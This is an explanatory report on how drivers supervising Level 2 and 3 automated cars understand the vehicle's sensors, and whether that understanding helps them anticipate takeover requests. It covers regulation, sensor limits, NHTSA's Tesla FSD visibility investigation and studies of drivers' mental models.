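# How supervising drivers learn what an automated car can sense, and whether it helps them anticipate takeover requests

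## Who supervises an automated car, and what a takeover request is

An automated car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself for part of a journey. In most such cars, a person still sits in the driver's seat and must take control when the automation cannot continue, perhaps because the motorway ends or roadworks have moved the lanes. This change of control is called a takeover, and the car signals the need for it with a takeover request. Research on takeovers has grown steeply since about 2010, much of it in driving simulators. One idea is that drivers would take over better if they understood what the car can and cannot sense, because they could then anticipate the request. Whether that is true depends partly on what the driver was supposed to be doing before the request, which differs from car to car.

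### What the person may do and must do

SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). Takeovers matter most at Levels 2 and 3.

At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed and distance while the driver watches the road throughout. Some Level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel. BMW's Highway Assistant allows this at up to 130 km/h while a camera monitors the driver's attention. According to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*, the crucial difference from Level 3 is that the driver remains responsible at all times. That includes responsibility for trouble the car has not flagged. Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu*, a Polish news article, says drivers using Tesla's supervised system must step in when danger arises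 even if the car signals no problem. Engineers call a failure without any warning a silent failure.

At Level 3 the car performs the whole driving task under set conditions, and the driver may look away. BMW told buyers of its Level 3 option, Personal Pilot L3, that they could edit e-mails or stream videos on the move. They still had to take back control on request. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) quotes the SAE definition of Level 3, which includes this duty: the system drives "with the expectation that the user is receptive" to requests to intervene and will respond appropriately. A sleeping driver does not meet that expectation. The manufacturer becomes liable while a Level 3 system is active, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026).

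Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* describes a Level 4 car as one that drives itself under set conditions and needs no supervision. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside could answer a takeover request. Mint's *Tesla opens sales of autonomous Cybercab for ‘select’ customers* describes the first invitations to private buyers.

The "set conditions" are called the operational design domain, which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances for which engineers designed the automation. This domain can be small. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that the American version of Drive Pilot, Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h).

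"Supervising driver" therefore means someone who watches the road constantly at Level 2, but someone who is ready to respond at Level 3. One person may have to do both in a single trip. BMW Group's *Road to autonomous driving* announced the first approval of a car that combined the two levels, a 7 Series with both Highway Assistant and Personal Pilot L3. Its driver could watch a film in a traffic jam, but had to watch the road once the jam cleared and the speed rose past 60 km/h, even with Highway Assistant steering.

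Strictly, an "automated driving system" is Level 3 or higher, but some studies also use the term for Level 2 systems.

### From the signal to steady driving

A takeover begins when the car approaches a system limit, a condition the automation cannot handle, and alerts the driver. Some limits are predictable, such as the exit from a motorway. Gruden and colleagues list others that arise during the drive: sensor failure, a collision ahead, roadworks and extreme weather. To alert the driver, BMW used visual signals and sounds, and researchers have also tried vibrating seats. Drivers react faster to sound and vibration than to a visual signal, possibly because driving already occupies the eyes, according to *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, a simulator study of takeover displays by Stanton, Eriksson and colleagues.

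The alert starts the time budget, which is the time left before the automation can no longer handle the situation. Researchers usually calculate it by assuming that the car keeps its current speed and lane, so a budget in seconds can be converted to a distance. Seven seconds is about 233 metres at 120 km/h and 117 metres at 60 km/h.

Within that distance the driver has a good deal to do. Stanton and colleagues divide the response into four stages:

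1. The driver looks up from the other activity and back to the road.
2. The driver scans the scene, works out what is happening and decides what to do.
3. The hands return to the wheel and the feet to the pedals.
4. The driver steers or brakes.

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on how long drivers take to respond to a takeover request. They define takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious input, which experimenters commonly detect when the steering wheel turns by more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10 per cent. Other researchers stop timing when the driver's hands touch the wheel, so figures from different studies may not measure the same thing. The most general figure in the review comes from an earlier meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases, in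 which the mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers gave a shorter average of 1.14 seconds, and Liang and colleagues warn against applying simulator results directly to the road.

Circumstances explain some of the variation in response times. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation made much less difference than traffic. Older drivers responded more slowly in one study, but age had no significant effect in another.

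Takeover times have a long right tail. Stanton and colleagues cite a median of 2.5 seconds from an earlier review, but some drivers in urgent situations needed up to 15 seconds. An average is therefore a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to take control too late.

Drivers tend to react sooner when the time budget is short, but they then drive worse. Experimenters most often use a budget of 7 seconds, yet Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers still have a weak grasp of the situation at that length. Researchers' recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm, so a longer budget is not always better.

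Liang and colleagues propose a simple sum in place of a fixed number:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left to deal with the problem once the driver has begun to act. Across ten studies with usable figures, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer implied by the recommended budget averaged 6.00 seconds. Most of a recommended budget is therefore for the time after the driver first touches the controls. These averages warrant some caution because the studies tested different speeds and drivers and used different criteria for a good takeover.

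Drivers take even longer to regain steady control. Gruden and colleagues combined data from two simulator experiments in which people took over repeatedly on a city road. Steering and speed settled eight to ten seconds after the takeover, while heart rate and skin conductance, two signs of arousal, took longer. A driver with a seven-second budget may therefore reach the obstacle before driving normally again. In three experiments by other researchers, which Gruden and colleagues cite, drivers were asked to say "stable" when they felt fully in control, and they took 11.5 to 28.7 seconds on average.

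Some drivers will not respond at all. In that case BMW's Level 3 system brought the car to a controlled standstill.

### UN Regulation 157

The main international rule for such systems is UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorway-type roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available. The regulation's term for a takeover request is "transition demand", and its standard safety concept gives the driver ten seconds to respond. That is three seconds more than experiments usually allow, but some takeovers take longer.

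The first version set a speed limit of 60 km/h. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted automated lane changes, but each country must write the regulation into its own law before anyone can use such a system on its roads. S&P Global counts only a few countries that have done so, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic. A separate rule, UN Regulation 171, governs advanced Level 2 systems. It permits hands-free motorway driving as long as the car constantly monitors the driver, and manufacturers find it much easier to introduce a system under this rule.

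### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Private customers in Europe and the United States can no longer buy most of the Level 3 cars once offered to them. In February 2026, heise online's *Autonomous Driving* listed three models with a Level 3 option in Germany: the BMW 7 Series and the Mercedes S-Class and EQS. The updated versions of all three lack it. BMW confirmed after its annual conference that "we no longer have a level 3 offer" (BMWBlog). Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3* dates the offer from 2024 to mid-2026, citing BMW's own overview. Mercedes-Benz's factsheet *MB.DRIVE* (2026) lists driving and parking assistance but no Level 3 product.

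The technology worked, but in too few places. BMW charged about €6,000 for a system that worked only up to 60 km/h, while its Level 2 assistant worked at more than twice that speed. In BMWBlog's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026), Joachim Post, BMW's head of development, attributed the withdrawal to weak demand. His counterpart at Mercedes, Jörg Burzer, conceded that Drive Pilot had come too early. Neither company has given up on Level 3. Mercedes representatives told WardsAuto that engineers were working on a version for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), but Mercedes has set no launch date.

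Drive Pilot was also the only certified Level 3 system that American drivers could buy, according to Jacobs. The next may come from General Motors, which plans to introduce eyes-off driving on an updated Cadillac (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

China is moving the other way, though more slowly than some headlines imply. In December 2025 its industry ministry gave conditional approval to two Level 3 cars, one from Changan and one from BAIC. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国工信部司长：自动驾驶即将进入商业化推广阶段* (2026), a ministry official said in October 2026 that work on a second batch was under way. The Changan may drive itself at up to 50 km/h on designated expressways in Chongqing, and the BAIC at up to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing. UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system* describes both as approved for sale,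 but Sina Auto's *工信部公布首批L3级自动驾驶车型准入许可，两款车暂不面向个人销售* (2026) reports that designated operators run the cars and the public can only hail rides in them. The Sina item is a machine-generated digest of social media posts, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the official references to conditional approvals and pilot schemes better than UA.News' description does.

BYD has a permit for Level 3 road tests at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026), and Volkswagen is testing in Hefei and aims to be ready in 2027. Their cars will have to meet China's first mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4, whose final text became public around the start of September, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026).

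Level 2 has become common. Global Times' *MIIT to outline standards for auto designing, R&D verification* (2026) puts the share of new Chinese passenger cars with Level 2 functions at 70 per cent in 2026, up from 64 per cent in the first three quarters of 2025. The takeover times and budgets above describe Level 3 driving, where they are measured from the moment of a request. But most people who supervise an automated car in late 2026 do so at Level 2, where they may have to act without any request.

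### The claim in four steps

The claim about sensing and takeovers uses two terms from psychology. A mental model is a person's lasting understanding of how a system works, which they use to explain and predict what it does. Situation awareness is perceiving what matters in the current situation, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next.

A driver may know that the car's cameras lose the lane markings in thick fog, and then notice fog ahead. Knowing about the cameras is part of the driver's mental model, while noticing the fog and expecting trouble is situation awareness. This driver can look up, assess the road and put both hands on the wheel before any signal sounds, which leaves nearly the whole time budget for the manoeuvre. At Level 2, the car may give no signal, and the same foresight could prompt the driver to take over without one.

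That is the attraction of the idea, but it needs several things to be true at once. A driver might know all about cameras and fog and still be reading when the fog arrives. Written out, the claim has four steps:

1. Takeover requests follow from what the car senses and fails to sense.
2. Drivers can learn what the car senses.
3. Drivers who have learned it can see a request coming.
4. Seeing a request coming makes the takeover safer.

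## What the car senses, and how a sensing limit becomes a takeover request

Many takeover requests result from limits in what the car can sense, but not all do. Some come from a rule engineers built in, such as a ban on automated driving in tunnels, and others from a fault inside the car. A car can also fail to sense something important and make no request.

### The sensors of a Level 3 car

Drive Pilot, the Level 3 system that Mercedes-Benz has since withdrawn, is a useful example because the company published its sensor list. According to Mercedes-Benz's *The front runner in automated driving and safety technologies* (2022), the car had a stereo camera behind the windscreen and more cameras in the exterior mirrors and rear window. It also had radar, ultrasonic sensors, a lidar in the radiator grille, microphones to pick up emergency vehicles and a wetness sensor in a wheel arch. A positioning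 system on the roof worked with a detailed digital map. Mercedes-Benz's *Redundancy for safe conditionally automated driving* (2022) puts the total at more than 30. The company combined sensors that work on different physical principles so that one type can confirm or correct another.

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light that arrives from each direction. That makes it the main sensor for anything painted or printed, such as lane markings and traffic signs. It does not measure distance directly. A stereo camera calculates distance from two lenses a known distance apart, because a nearby object shifts more between the two images than a remote one does:

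distance = focal length × lens spacing ÷ shift between the images

The shift shrinks as the distance grows, so accuracy drops quickly. If an object is twice as far away, the same small error in measuring the shift produces four times the error in the estimated distance.

Cameras work poorly in many of the conditions that make it hard for people to see. Mercedes-Benz warns in an owner's manual that snow, rain, fog, heavy spray, glare, direct sunlight and greatly varying light may impair Distance Pilot DISTRONIC, a driver-assistance system that controls speed and distance. A driver can lower the sun visor, or work out where a faded lane runs from the movement of the cars in front, but software that searches for painted lines may pick the wrong one. Volvo's *Limitations of Pilot Assist*, a page of the owner's manual for the company's Level 2 system, warns that the system may mistake roadside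 barriers and traffic cones for lane markings. Kerbs, road repairs and strong shadows can also cause problems.

Radar sends out radio waves and times their echoes to measure the distance to an object. A change in the frequency of the echo gives the speed at which the object is approaching or receding, which people judge poorly by eye. Car radar uses waves about 4 mm long, which pass through fog far better than light does and work equally well in the dark, although heavy rain or wet snow on the sensor cover can weaken them. Radar gives only a coarse outline of an object and cannot detect paint on the road.

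Stationary objects are a particular problem for radar. Signs, bridges and drain covers constantly return echoes, and a car that braked for all of them would be unusable, so engineers often program the software to discount echoes from stationary objects. Volvo warns that Pilot Assist's camera and radar cannot detect every stationary obstacle, including some that block the road completely. Drivers may find this hard to believe because a stopped lorry is easy for them to see.

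Lidar works like radar but uses pulses of laser light, usually infrared. The reflected pulses produce a three-dimensional set of points, each with a precise distance. Lidar works at night because it supplies its own light, but droplets of fog, rain and spray scatter its pulses much as they scatter visible light, so fog reduces its range just as it reduces how far a driver can see. Mercedes-Benz considers lidar indispensable for Level 3, while Tesla relies on cameras alone for its supervised Level 2 system.

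Ultrasonic sensors send out sound pulses too high-pitched for people to hear and time the echoes. They reach only a few metres, which is enough for parking and slow traffic, but at motorway speed the car covers that distance in a fraction of a second. Mud or snow on the sensor can block the sound.

The map is different because it describes road that the car has not reached yet. A satellite receiver calculates the car's position from the travel times of satellite signals, but an ordinary one can be wrong by several metres, more than the width of a lane, and tunnels block the signals. Mercedes-Benz used a more accurate receiver, matched its readings against the other sensors and the map, and reported a resulting accuracy of a few centimetres.

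Shadows and dirty lenses do not affect a stored map, and it shows the road around bends that neither the driver nor a camera can see past. Georges Massing, Mercedes-Benz's vice-president for automated driving, told the map supplier HERE Technologies that the map acts like another sensor at night or in snow, when the camera performs poorly. But if workers move the lanes, the map is wrong until somebody updates it.

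### From raw signal to request

Suppose a car with such sensors is driving itself in a motorway jam and there are roadworks ahead. The camera produces millions of brightness values. Software, usually a neural network, picks out what look like vehicles, cones and painted lines, and gives each a confidence score. Other software combines these detections with the radar echoes and lidar points, so a car found by all three sensors becomes a single object with a position and a speed. The painted lines become lane boundaries, and the positioning system places everything on the map.

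The automation steers and brakes using this model of the surroundings. It also checks whether the car is within its operational design domain, which means that the car is on an approved stretch of motorway, it is below the system's speed limit, and the road has lane markings and no cones. If one of these conditions fails, or will soon fail, the car issues a takeover request.

This check uses only information from the earlier stages. If the software has failed to detect the cones and the map does not show the roadworks, the check finds nothing wrong.

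The domain can also be narrower than the sensors would allow. The Mercedes-Benz S-Class manual lists darkness among the conditions that rule out Drive Pilot, even though radar and lidar both work in the dark. The list also includes tunnels, low outside temperatures and the absence of a suitable vehicle in front. Even a driver who knew exactly how each sensor works could not deduce that last condition. It has more to do with the job Mercedes-Benz approved the system for, following other traffic in a queue, than with any inability to sense an empty lane. For requests of this kind, knowing the rule is more useful than understanding the sensors.

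Turning a sensor signal into a takeover request also takes time. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, divided this time into intervals when it questioned Tesla about driving in poor visibility. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how long the system takes to recognise fog or glare after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged. It also asks for the time from detection to any alert, and from the alert to disengagement. The driver can use only the time after the alert, and any delay before it leaves less road in which to respond.

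Some newer systems do not have such separate stages. In an end-to-end system, one neural network converts camera images into a driving path and need not produce a list of named objects along the way. The car may still show its driver the vehicles and lanes it has detected, but that picture could come from a separate output and differ from what the network used to choose its path. For each crash, NHTSA asks Tesla for recreations of the on-screen picture and, separately, for renderings of the planned path, but the request does not show how closely the two match.

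### How a system can estimate its own performance

To warn the driver early, the car has to estimate how well the automation will work further along the road. If it checked only present conditions, every request would come late.

De Campos, Knauss and colleagues (2024), in *Towards self-aware vehicle automation for improved usability and safer automation mediation*, built such an estimator into a Volvo XC90 with Pilot Assist, which they call an automated driving system although it is Level 2. They recorded when Pilot Assist was available but did not examine its software. They collected 20 hours of data on a 60 km route of town streets, rural roads and motorway. They labelled the recordings for features such as lane markings, junctions, roundabouts and vehicles ahead, and looked for features associated with the system being available.

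The result was a short list of suitable conditions: a motorway or rural road, a visible centre marking, a straight or gently curving lane, and no roundabout or turn on the planned route. City streets dropped out because the researchers judged them too complex for this system, even where it was willing to switch on. With a stored description of the route, the estimator could then find the next unsuitable stretch. In its simplest form the prediction is a division:

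time until the automation becomes unsuitable = distance to the next unsuitable stretch ÷ speed

A car travelling at 80 km/h reaches a roundabout 1,100 metres away in about 50 seconds. The prototype showed the driver this time, along with the time until the automation would be suitable again.

Estimating the system's present performance takes different evidence, such as intermittent detection of lane markings or falling confidence scores. De Campos and colleagues refined their model beyond the fixed list of road features by using variations in the system's behaviour, which they attributed to its sensors and other internal components.

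While driving, their prototype had advance information about a roundabout but not about traffic or weather, such as a fog bank. They could therefore assess the usefulness of traffic and weather information only in simulation.

### Two limits at 80 km/h

In *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether spoken explanations help drivers understand a Level 3 car. Their simulated car drove at 80 km/h and could not handle curves with a radius under 230 metres or visibility under 40 metres. It issued a takeover request ten seconds before reaching either limit.

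At 80 km/h a car covers 22.2 metres a second, so ten seconds' warning requires information about the road 222 metres ahead. At 60 km/h the distance is 167 metres, and at 130 km/h, the highest speed that UN Regulation 157 allows, it is 361 metres.

The curve presents little difficulty. Matsuo and colleagues took the figure of 230 metres from Japanese road design rules, which set it as the minimum radius for a design speed of 80 km/h. A car going round such a curve at that speed accelerates sideways at

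22.2² ÷ 230 ≈ 2.1 m/s²

or about a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. The radius stays the same from day to day, so a map can store it. Once the car has located itself on the map, it can issue the request 222 metres before the curve, even if a hill or a lorry hides the bend. Without a map, the camera would have to measure the bend in two thin painted lines at that distance.

Visibility changes by the hour, so no permanent map can store it. If the car has no outside information and requests a takeover when measured visibility drops below 40 metres, it has already reached its limit and the time budget is zero. At 80 km/h, the car covers 40 metres in only 1.8 seconds. It travels 59 metres in 2.65 seconds, the average takeover time in Liang and colleagues' review, so a typical driver would first touch the controls beyond the furthest point visible when the request sounded.

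Braking does not solve the problem either. To stop within 40 metres from 80 km/h, the car would have to brake immediately at about 6.2 m/s², which is hard braking even on a dry road. After a one-second delay, only 18 metres remain, and stopping in that distance would take nearly 14 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

The car can better predict when it will reach the limit if the fog thickens gradually, because the software could extrapolate from the trend. If visibility falls by 10 metres every second, a reading of 140 metres comes ten seconds before the limit. A dense fog bank offers no such trend because the air is clear until the car is almost inside, so the car would have to judge the visibility within the bank from 222 metres away. Weather reports or warnings from vehicles ahead could supply the missing information, and slowing down would reduce the distance needed.

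In a simulator, researchers decide where the fog begins and can schedule the takeover request to the second. Experiments that give drivers ten seconds' notice of fog therefore assume the car can predict fog that far ahead, which a real car may not be able to do.

A driver's foresight could help most here. A driver may see a fog bank ahead, or remember a fog warning on the radio, while the car still measures normal visibility. Judging the exact limit would be harder. In Matsuo and colleagues' scenario, thin fog with visibility above 40 metres triggers no takeover request, and few people could tell 40 metres of visibility from 60 by eye.

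### Which requests a driver could foresee

*How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues) lists poor weather, roadworks, tunnels, merges and night-time as conditions in which Level 3 lane-keeping systems are not designed to operate. A person looking at the road could see any of these coming. Mercedes-Benz's list for Drive Pilot adds several that are harder to anticipate. The table sorts the main causes of takeover requests by what the driver could notice and what the car could use to give an early warning.

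| Cause of the request | What the driver could notice beforehand | What the car could use to warn early |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway exit or end of the approved route | Road signs, navigation instructions | Map and planned route |
| Tunnel | Road signs, the tunnel itself | Map |
| Sharp curve | Road signs, the bend if nothing hides it | Map |
| Roadworks | Warning signs, cones | Recently updated map, otherwise cameras |
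| Fog or heavy rain | The sky and the road ahead, a weather forecast | Weather reports, a steady fall in visibility |
| Worn or missing lane markings | The road surface a short way ahead | Records from earlier drives, otherwise cameras |
| No suitable vehicle in front | The growing gap, if the driver knows the rule | Little more than the driver has |
| Internal fault | Nothing on the road | Self-diagnosis, if it finds the fault in time |

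Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied eight driving assessors in a car that seemed to drive itself but was controlled by a hidden driver. The experimenter gave an urgent takeover request whenever the gap to the vehicle in front grew to more than five seconds, which is 83 metres at 60 km/h. Anyone can see a gap of that size, but a driver who didn't know the rule would have no reason to take it for a warning, because an emptier road normally makes driving easier.

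A motorway exit is the easiest case to foresee, but the system in this study did not issue a takeover request for one. It followed only the main carriageway, so participants had to watch the navigation instructions and take over themselves if they wanted to exit.

Internal faults are at the other extreme. A driver can't foresee a failing steering motor by watching the road or by knowing how fog affects cameras. Drive Pilot had duplicate steering, braking and power systems, so that if one failed the car could recognise the failure and still hand over safely. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a hazard analysis that found 87 potentially unsafe control actions in an automated lane keeping system, with causes ranging from sensor limitations to software faults and drivers' overreliance. They also let their experimenter issue some takeover requests at random, to imitate events that nobody could expect.

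### Silent failures

A silent failure occurs when the automation does not cope with a situation and issues no takeover request. It can start when the system misses an object, such as a stationary lorry, or does not detect that its own view has deteriorated. The system may detect no vehicles both when the road is empty and when glare hides it, so it needs another way to tell these cases apart.

Engineers therefore add a detector for degraded conditions, which checks whether the image is good enough to drive by. If the detector is too sensitive, the driver receives false alarms and the car slows for no reason. If it is not sensitive enough, the car continues into conditions it cannot handle. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other.

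Silent failures are an exception to the first step of the claim, because the car fails to sense something but doesn't request a takeover. Understanding the sensors would be most useful in these situations, since the driver has no warning except their own judgement.

NHTSA has been investigating possible failures of this kind in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the investigation began in October 2024, after manufacturers' mandatory crash reports revealed four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that can precede a recall. By then NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

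The alleged defect is in the degradation detector. In the crashes that NHTSA had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash, which left no time to act. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA suspects that there may be more, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling made such crashes hard to find.

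Tesla introduced the detector when it began to remove radar from its cars in mid-2021. It started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also said publicly that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon counting", eliminates the effect of glare. In March, NHTSA had no information on when that change reached customers or which cars had it.

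In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests. It asks which conditions of reduced visibility the system cannot recognise, and why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Removing the chime is significant if, as Stanton and colleagues report, drivers react faster to sound than to a visual signal. NHTSA also quotes Tesla's publicity, including a claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether such statements imply more capability than the system has. The agency writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have been aware that conditions had impaired FSD or that it was up to them to intervene.

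The investigation has not yet produced a finding. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. Those eight include the data on individual crashes and the full list of alerts. The question about conditions the system cannot recognise kept its August deadline. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), an article about a Tesla crash on 13 October, still treats the investigation as open.

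## What a driver's mental model of the car's sensing contains, and how it forms

NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine Tesla crashes may not have been aware that poor visibility had impaired the system. They may never have learned that glare and fog affect cameras, which would be a gap in their mental models, or they may have known this but not noticed the glare.

### What a mental model is

Two books called *Mental Models* appeared in 1983 and used the term differently. In one, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird argued that people reason by picturing a situation and checking what is true in the picture. Someone who hears that a lorry is ahead of a van and the van is ahead of a car pictures the three in a row, sees that the lorry is ahead of the car, and soon forgets the picture. The other book, edited by Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens, was about lasting knowledge of how a device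 or physical system works. In one chapter, people who thought of electric current as flowing water did better on questions about batteries, while those who thought of it as a moving crowd did better on questions about resistors.

Driving researchers mostly use the term "mental model" as Gentner and Stevens did. Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2025), in *I don't know if I use it*, define it as an internal representation of what automation can and cannot do. The exact definition is still disputed, according to *An overview of the mental model theory*, an online introduction. But most writers accept that a model mirrors the structure of a system as the person perceives it, so a driver's model of a car can be wrong even if it is detailed and consistent.

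A driver's mental model can also be technically wrong but still useful. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, cite Donald Norman's argument that functional accuracy matters more than technical accuracy. For example, a driver who thinks radar can't detect stationary objects is mistaken, because radar does receive their echoes, but the belief still gives the driver good reason to brake for a stopped car.

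A mental model of a car's sensing has four parts. Suppose a Level 2 car with a camera and radar is approaching a car that has stopped on a motorway. A driver with a complete model would know:

1. what the sensors register: the radar receives an echo from the stopped car;
2. what the software recognises: it may discount that echo, as it does echoes from signs and bridges;
3. where the limits lie: the system follows moving traffic but may not react to a vehicle that is already stationary;
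4. what the car does at a limit: it may continue at its set speed without a warning.

To avoid the crash, a driver only needs to know that the car may not stop and may not give a warning. A driver who also knows about echoes and software can understand why, and that knowledge might help in a case the manual does not mention, such as a load that has fallen off a lorry.

Many people seem to overestimate how reliably an automated car will warn them. Metz, Wörle and Neukum (2024), in *An Online-Survey on User Expectations and Mental Model of Automated Driving*, surveyed 211 people from a German panel of test drivers. More than 90 per cent expected a Level 3 car to warn them early. The car should do so when it detects a limit in time, but in a silent failure it gives no warning, and these drivers would still be waiting for one.

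### How it differs from situation awareness, trust and mode awareness

Suppose the driver knows all four things but is looking at an exit sign and has not noticed the stopped car ahead. The driver has a correct mental model but lacks situation awareness, so the model does not help.

Drivers can also expect too much of the car. Metz and colleagues describe test-track studies by Trent Victor and colleagues in which 28 per cent of participants in a partially automated car crashed into an obstacle, although eye-tracking showed they were looking at it. When the researchers asked why they had not responded, 13 per cent said they had not realised they needed to intervene. Some had been unsure, or had assumed the car could handle the situation.

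Trust is the willingness to rely on the car. Two drivers who know the same things about radar may rely on it to different degrees, for instance because one is more cautious. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) studied adaptive cruise control (ACC), which keeps a set speed and a set distance from the vehicle ahead. When ACC failed, users' mental models influenced how they reacted, but their trust in the system did not. This finding supports assessing knowledge and trust separately, as DeGuzman and Donmez (2021) did when they surveyed 102 owners and 262 non-owners of driver-assistance systems about how the two are related.

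Mode awareness is knowing which functions are currently active and what they leave to the driver. The mental model includes the rule that braking cancels cruise control, and mode awareness is knowing, after braking, that cruise control is now off. The rule is hard to learn because it varies from car to car. Kim and colleagues compared the manuals of nine brands and found that braking switches off different functions in different models. They also surveyed 838 people about who would be in control after various interventions. If the driver of a Level 2 car braked, 87 per cent thought the driver would then control the speed, but only 77 per cent thought the driver would also be steering.

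### What drivers actually believe

Novakazi (2025) combined four studies in *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving* to find out how drivers understand automation and what shapes their understanding. The studies formed the core of *Design for Perception* (2023), the thesis Novakazi wrote as an industrial doctoral student with Volvo Cars.

| Study | Place and date | Participants | Method | Levels |
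|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Germany, Spain, China and the United States, 2018 | 2,120 people who completed the questionnaire | Online survey about where and when they used their car's systems | 1 and 2 |
| II | Gothenburg, 2018–2019 | 132 cars, 12 drivers interviewed | Seven months of data from everyday driving, then interviews | 1 and 2 |
| III | San Francisco Bay Area, 2019 | 20 first-time users | Road drives with a person secretly playing the part of the automation, interviews before and after | 2 and 4 |
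| IV | Gothenburg, 2022 | 16 first-time users | Similar road drives with two display designs, interviews afterwards | 2 and 3 |

At every level of automation, drivers' understanding centred on the questions of when they could use the system, what the vehicle did, and what they themselves could or should do. Novakazi sorted their answers under 11 headings, including road and traffic conditions, the car's abilities, its limitations and the attention it required.

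None of the 11 headings is about sensors. Participants spoke as though the car were aware of its surroundings, and one said that "it would actually notice the car and slow down". Novakazi stresses that such remarks describe what drivers believe, not what the cameras can do. The drivers had views about the car's limits and behaviour, but apparently gave little thought to what the sensors register or how software interprets it.

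Drivers' beliefs also differed from what the engineers intended. In Study I, people often used their systems on roads and in weather outside the operational design domain. In Studies III and IV, participants judged a system more capable the less they had to do themselves. But many participants in Study IV erred on the side of caution by thinking they had to supervise the car at both levels, and they did not see the point of having two.

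Novakazi identifies six influences on how drivers perceive a system. Four of them (preconceptions, previous experience, trust and a sense of how safe the system is) affect what a driver expects to perceive. The other two are the car's behaviour on the road and the information it gives through displays, sounds and vibration. Drivers compare what they perceive with what they expected, then keep or revise their mental model.

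These results describe drivers' beliefs well, but they don't show how common each belief is or which influence is strongest. Only one researcher coded the data, although colleagues reviewed the interpretations.

### Where the beliefs come from

Some beliefs form before the first drive. Metz and colleagues cite earlier research in which a system's brand name and advertising affected what drivers expected of it. One of Novakazi's participants trusted a car because of the brand's reputation for reliability. Another claimed to have read about the system used in Study IV and thought it worked well in the city, although it was a prototype that existed only for the study.

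Official descriptions may not correct such ideas. Metz and colleagues gave half of their participants the SAE account of Level 3 and the other half a plainer one from BASt, the German road research institute. The two groups understood the system equally well. Nearly everyone knew that the car would request a takeover if the system failed. But only 42 per cent recognised that a Level 2 "Motorway Pilot" did not fit the description they had read, a lower share than guessing would produce.

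Manuals list the limits, but Novakazi cites research showing that drivers find manuals too technical and abstract and make little use of them. Even drivers who read the manual may keep their mistaken beliefs. In *Understanding Lane-Keeping Assist*, an on-road study, Sullivan and Flannagan gave 32 drivers excerpts from the manual and as much time as they needed to read them. Each driver then made five 90-minute trips, one a week, in a car with ACC and steering assistance. After each trip, the researchers asked how strongly the driver agreed that ACC detects vehicles of all sizes. The manuals clearly state that it may miss small ones, yet average agreement was 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 and did not change over the five trips.

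Sullivan and Flannagan suggest that a newcomer may understand the system by comparing it to something familiar, perhaps even a human operator. A driver who compares it to a human operator judges what the car can detect by what they can see themselves. If they can easily see a motorcycle ahead, they assume the car has detected it too. The comparison is right often enough to seem sound, for instance in fog, but it fails for a stopped lorry.

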